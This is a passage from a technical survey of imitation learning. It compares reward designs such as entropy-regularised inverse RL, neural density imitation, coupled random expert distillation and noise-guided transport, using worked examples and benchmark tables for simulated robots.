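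where $s'$ is the next state and $f$ can be any function of the state, within technical limits. The terms in $f$ are called potential shaping. Over a whole run they add up to $f$ of the starting state, whatever the learner does, so they don't affect which policy is best. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar result for continuous states and actions, where the reward can also take any value on pairs that the expert has no chance of visiting.

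With only one state, shaping adds the same constant to every action's reward, so it can't change the difference between A and B. Because the expert takes A ten times as often as B, the reward for A must exceed the reward for B by $\lambda\log 10$. A support reward gives A and B the same value, so it can't produce the expert's frequencies even with the bonus.

### What the bonus does to a support reward

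Suppose the learner gets the 0-or-1 support reward and an entropy bonus with $\lambda = 1$. It then picks A, B and C with probability 0.30 each and D with probability 0.11. D keeps some probability because an entropy bonus gives every action a non-zero chance, as *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the probability of D falls to about 0.00002, and A, B and C have almost exactly one third each.

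This policy is at a total variation distance of about 0.57 from the expert. The bonus stops the learner from always picking C, but it makes the learner pick all supported actions equally often, which is right only if the expert does too.

In longer tasks the learner may not even choose equally, because it also counts future bonuses. Suppose the delivery robot has two supported actions until it delivers and only one afterwards. Delivering then ends its chance to earn bonuses. The support reward is the same for all supported policies, so we can leave it out and measure the remaining value $V$ in units of $\lambda$. For a learner that never leaves the support,

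$$V = \log\left(1 + e^{0.9V}\right),$$

which gives $V \approx 1.80$ and a waiting probability of 0.84. The expert's is 0.5. The learner's true value is 0.66, compared with the expert's 0.91. The reward $\log\pi_E$ avoids this problem because its average cancels the expert's bonus at every step, so waiting brings no extra gain.

*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that the best policy is also unique under other smooth, strongly convex penalties on the learner's action probabilities, so the bonus doesn't have to be entropy. Deterministic experts don't fit this setting. With entropy, for example, the reward for every action they avoid would have to be minus infinity.

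### Why this leads back to cloning

To use $\log\pi_E$ as a reward, we need the expert's action probabilities, which we can only estimate from the demonstrations. Belomestny and colleagues estimate them with a form of maximum likelihood that they describe as equivalent to behavioural cloning.

If we then train a learner on the reward $\log\hat\pi$, where $\hat\pi$ is the cloned policy, the best policy is $\hat\pi$ itself in every state, including unfamiliar ones where the clone's predictions are unreliable. After practising in the environment, the learner would end up with the policy it could have copied at the start. Knowing $\pi_E$ exactly would solve the problem, but using an estimate brings back the compounding errors that practice was supposed to prevent.

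A more useful reward also has to depend on how familiar the state is. RED's reward does, but it doesn't include the expert's frequencies. The occupancy measure includes both state familiarity and these frequencies.

### Splitting the divergence

Kim and colleagues start from the KL divergence between the learner's occupancy measure and the expert's. With a minus sign, so that larger is better, it splits into two parts:

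$$-\mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi\,\|\,\rho_E) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\rho_\pi}[\log\rho_E(s,a)] + H(\rho_\pi).$$

The expectation averages a fixed reward, $\log\rho_E$, which is high for pairs the expert visits often. The entropy of the learner's occupancy measure, $H(\rho_\pi)$, is the average of $-\log\rho_\pi(s,a)$, which penalizes each pair more the more often the learner visits it. The whole expression is at most zero, and equals zero only when the learner's frequencies match the expert's.

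If we drop $H(\rho_\pi)$, only the fixed reward $\log\rho_E$ is left, and the learner in the four-action example always picks A, at a distance of 0.10 from the expert. If we keep $H(\rho_\pi)$ but replace $\log\rho_E$ with a support reward that strictly rules out D, the learner picks A, B and C equally often, at a distance of 0.57. The learner matches the expert's frequencies only when the objective includes both $H(\rho_\pi)$ and $\log\rho_E$.

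GAIL's classifier supplies both kinds of information at once, because it compares $\rho_E$ with $\rho_\pi$ directly.

The entropy of the occupancy measure, $H(\rho_\pi)$, is the average entropy of the learner's actions plus the entropy of the states it visits. Substituting the ordinary entropy bonus makes the computation much easier but leaves out the entropy of the states.

For example, suppose an expert starts at a fork, goes to room X 70% of the time and room Y 30%, then stays there. The reward $\log\rho_E$ is higher in X by $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85 per step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this adds up to about 84 over the rest of the run. The bonus for randomising at the fork is at most $\log 2$, or 0.69, and is received only once, so the learner goes to X almost every time. With the full entropy $H(\rho_\pi)$, Y becomes more rewarding as the learner visits X more often, and the best policy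 goes to Y in 30% of runs.

To match frequencies, a reward of $\log\pi_E$ therefore needs the ordinary entropy bonus, and a reward of $\log\rho_E$ needs the entropy of the occupancy measure. In practice the relation is less clear. Arulkumaran and Lillrank found no correlation between the best size of the ordinary entropy bonus and whether tuning removed GMMIL's penalty for the learner's own behaviour.

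### Estimating the density directly

Kim and colleagues turned this formula into a method called neural density imitation. A neural network first estimates $\log\rho_E$ from the demonstrations. A learner then trains with this estimate as its fixed reward, together with a substitute for $H(\rho_\pi)$.

$H(\rho_\pi)$ needs a substitute because there is no known formula for $\rho_\pi$. The learner can sample state-action pairs from it but can't compute their probabilities. Kim and colleagues derived a lower bound on $H(\rho_\pi)$ that the learner can estimate from samples. Apart from a constant, the bound combines the ordinary entropy bonus with a measure of how predictable the next state is from the current one. The next state is easiest to predict where the learner acts least randomly, so raising both quantities together pushes the learner towards states where its behaviour is still predictable,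 and then makes it vary its actions there.

Kim and colleagues tested the method in 2020 on five simulated robots, with one full demonstration and five training runs for each. Their better version, which used an energy-based model for the density, reached at least 97% of the expert's average score on every robot. GAIL ranged from 4% on the humanoid to 91% on Hopper. RED never got above 21%, but they ran it without the cloned starting policy that Wang and colleagues had needed on some tasks.

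Density estimates can also fail. With a different density model, the method scored only 555 on Ant, compared with the expert's 4,362. Kim and colleagues found that the model had assigned high density to the wrong regions and that the learner had settled there.

They also varied the weight on the bound's state term. A weight close to zero leaves little more than the ordinary entropy bonus. To measure imitation separately from the score, they calculated the KL divergence between the learner's and the expert's action probabilities in the states the learner visited. They then divided it by the divergence for a random policy. The table gives the results for HalfCheetah, where the expert scored 4,142.

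| Weight on the state part | True score | Difference from the expert's actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 5,697 | 0.32 |
| 0.005 | 4,511 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 103 | 1.41 |

With the lowest weight, the robot ran faster than the expert but imitated it less closely. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the learner concentrating on the expert's most common behaviour, as in the fork example. On all five robots, the average difference from the expert was larger at the lowest weight than at the middle one, although on some the gap was within the spread between runs. With the highest weight, the learner's objective was mainly to visit as many different pairs as possible, and it imitated the expert worse than a random policy did.

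This test supports the theory better than scores alone could, since ranking by true score would have put the weaker imitator first. But it compares actions state by state, so it doesn't show whether the learner visited each state as often as the expert did.

### Two predictors instead of one

Arulkumaran and Lillrank asked whether RED would improve if its reward changed during training, as in adversarial methods. Li and colleagues' coupled distributional random expert distillation (CDRED) has such a reward. It trains one predictor on the expert's pairs and another on the learner's. Both predictors learn to copy the same five random networks, using distributional RND so that their errors also reflect visit counts.

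Each predictor's unfamiliarity score for a pair is a weighted sum of the two terms in distributional RND, with a weight of 0.9 on the ordinary RND error and 0.1 on the estimate of $1/\sqrt{n}$ for a pair seen $n$ times. If $b_E$ is the score from the expert's predictor and $b_\pi$ the score from the learner's, the reward in their experiments is

$$R = \sigma\left[-\zeta\, b_E + (1-\zeta)\, b_\pi\right], \qquad \zeta = 0.8.$$

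The learner loses reward on pairs unlike the expert's and gains a smaller amount on pairs new to it. The table shows the reward for made-up scores, with $\sigma = 1$.

| Pair | $b_E$ | $b_\pi$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the expert's, new to the learner | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Like the expert's, familiar to the learner | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unlike the expert's, new to the learner | 1 | 1 | −0.6 |
| Unlike the expert's, familiar to the learner | 1 | 0 | −0.8 |

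Early in training, an agent whose behaviour is nothing like the expert's gets a reward of −0.8 for repeating itself and −0.6 for trying something new. It therefore benefits from exploring even before it finds anything the expert does.

CDRED runs inside a world model, a set of networks that predict the consequences of actions. An encoder converts each observation into a shorter vector, the latent state, and another network predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. Before each move, the program samples many short sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, and favours those with the highest predicted reward.

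CDRED's reward predictors also take latent states as input and train jointly with the rest of the model. When Li and colleagues used raw observations instead, performance dropped slightly on a simple task and the method failed completely on a high-dimensional one. RED's predictor uses raw observations, so part of CDRED's success may come from better inputs.

### How well coupled distillation works

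Li and colleagues' main adversarial baseline was IQ-MPC, their own earlier method, which also uses a world model. They also tested IQ-Learn, which has no world model and, in continuous control, trains its policy and value function against each other. The table gives success rates on six Meta-World tasks, in which a simulated robot arm handles objects. Each method had 100 demonstrations per task and three training runs.

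| Task | Cloning | IQ-Learn | IQ-MPC | CDRED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box Close | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| Bin Picking | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| Reach Wall | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| Stick Pull | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.92 |
| Stick Push | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.23 | 0.94 |
| Soccer | 0.04 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.81 |

CDRED did best on every task. The comparison with IQ-MPC is the most informative because both methods use a world model. Li and colleagues say that IQ-MPC's equivalent of a classifier became too strong for the policy to learn from, despite a gradient penalty.

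CDRED's advantage was smaller on other tasks. On three manipulation tasks from the ManiSkill2 benchmark, it succeeded in 84% to 93% of episodes and beat the best baseline by 2 to 8 percentage points. On the DeepMind Control Suite (DMControl), a set of simulated movement tasks, CDRED and IQ-MPC did about equally well on three of six tasks. On two others, IQ-MPC learned a good policy but lost it during long training, and on the sixth, IQ-MPC never reached expert level.

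CDRED also reached nearly expert performance on a humanoid walking task. SAIL, Wang and colleagues' method, which multiplies a support reward by an adversarial one, failed to learn the same task. Unlike CDRED, SAIL had no world model, so this doesn't show which reward is better.

Li and colleagues report, as further evidence of stability, that CDRED's average gradients were between about 170 and 17,000 times smaller than IQ-MPC's. This is weak evidence by itself, because gradient size also depends on the scale of the loss.

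In the test most relevant to a comparison with RED, Li and colleagues removed the learner's predictor and kept only the expert's. In their published curves, the coupled version, which uses both predictors, learned faster on a simple task and performed better on a complex one, but they give no final figures. They attribute the difference to the uncoupled reward being close to zero far from the expert. This explanation fits RED's exponential reward better than the linear reward in their main experiments, which keeps falling as the expert predictor's score rises. The exploration bonus may be a better explanation.

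### Does coupled distillation match frequencies?

The reward contains information about both the expert and the learner, which distribution matching requires. But it weights the two unequally, which changes the result.

Suppose each score in the four-action example is exactly one over the square root of the pair's frequency. With $\zeta = 0.5$, the scores would cancel when the learner matches the expert, so A, B and C would all have a reward of 0. Any action the learner then overused would have a negative reward. In this simple case the method would match the expert's distribution.

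With $\zeta = 0.8$ and the same matching frequencies, the rewards are −0.63 for A, −2.0 for B and −6.0 for C, so the learner can earn more by taking A more often. The three rewards become equal only when the learner's frequencies are about 0.99, 0.01 and 0.0007. Their distance from the expert's frequencies is 0.09, hardly better than the 0.10 for always picking A.

The real method is probably even further from matching frequencies. The learner's predictor trains on all the behaviour collected, and as these data grow, $b_\pi$ shrinks for everything the learner does regularly. The expert's data don't grow, so the reward becomes increasingly like a fixed one. In addition, most of each score is the ordinary RND error, which goes to zero on every well-learned pair, whether common or rare. Finally, the policy network trains with an entropy bonus, but the planner that chooses the actions maximises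 predicted reward and has no such bonus.

CDRED is therefore better described as a support reward with a mild preference for common actions and a bonus for exploring early in training. Li and colleagues similarly say that the learner's term matters most at the start, and that the expert's term then keeps the policy near the expert's behaviour. When they varied $\zeta$ on the walking humanoid, lower values sometimes sped up learning, but the model could fail to learn if $\zeta$ was too low.

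### Equal weights in noise-guided transport

Noise-guided transport, the method of Blondé and colleagues, gives the expert and the learner equal weight. It uses a single predictor, whose error $h$ training pushes down on the expert's pairs and up on the learner's. In the example with four actions, suppose the learner always picks A. The training loss is then

$$L = \underbrace{0.9\,h(A) + 0.09\,h(B) + 0.01\,h(C)}_{\text{expert}} - \underbrace{h(A)}_{\text{learner}} = -0.1\,h(A) + 0.09\,h(B) + 0.01\,h(C).$$

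Suppose the limit on the slope of $h$ lets the errors for any two actions differ by at most 1. The lowest possible loss is then −0.1, reached for example when $h(A) = 1$ and $h(B) = h(C) = 0$. With these values, the reward $\exp(-h)$ is 0.37 for A and 1 for B and C, so the learner starts to take B and C more often. The lowest loss is minus the earth mover's distance, which is 0.1 because the learner would have to move a tenth of its choices from A to B and C to match the expert.

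If the learner's frequencies match the expert's, $L$ is zero for every possible $h$, so training doesn't push $h$ toward the same value for all three actions. Any differences left over from earlier can then move the learner away from the match until the next updates correct it. GAIL's ideal classifier avoids this because, when the frequencies match, it gives the same output for every pair that the learner or the expert visits.

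The link to the earth mover's distance is exact only if $h$ can be any function within the steepness limit. In practice $h$ is the error of one network in copying another, so the lowest loss the method finds may underestimate the distance. Blondé and colleagues also prove that the steepness of $h$ is at most the steepness of the error function times the sum of the two networks' steepnesses. If all three steepnesses are 1, the limit is 2 instead of 1, which only rescales the distance. They don't try to enforce a limit of exactly 1 and report that keeping the steepness close to 1 is enough.

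They prove another result about small samples. If $\hat L$ is the loss calculated from $n$ independent expert pairs and $n$ independent learner pairs, then

$$P\left(|\hat L - L| \ge \varepsilon\right) \le \exp\left(-\frac{\varepsilon^2 n}{d^2}\right),$$

where $d$ is the largest distance between any two inputs. (The standard inequality behind this result has an extra factor of 2 on the right.) The bound says little about the hardest task. The humanoid has 393 inputs, and if each ranged over an interval of length 1, $d$ would be about 19.8. With 50 pairs and $\varepsilon = 1$, the bound on the probability is 0.88. The proof also treats $h$ as chosen in advance, but the method trains $h$ on the same expert pairs.

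The evidence for the method is therefore experimental. The method learned to control the humanoid from as few as 20 recorded transitions, even when the recordings contained successive states without actions. Only one other method, which used a diffusion model as its classifier, made much progress on the humanoid.

This success depended on the error function. The humanoid didn't learn with simpler error functions, but it did with a histogram loss, for which the predictor outputs a probability for each of 21 ranges of values instead of a single number. FiLM, the network design that had made RND usable in Nikulin and colleagues' offline agent, didn't help here.

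Both noise-guided transport and the version of RED by Blondé and colleagues used soft actor-critic, which includes the ordinary entropy bonus, so the bonus alone can't explain why noise-guided transport did better.
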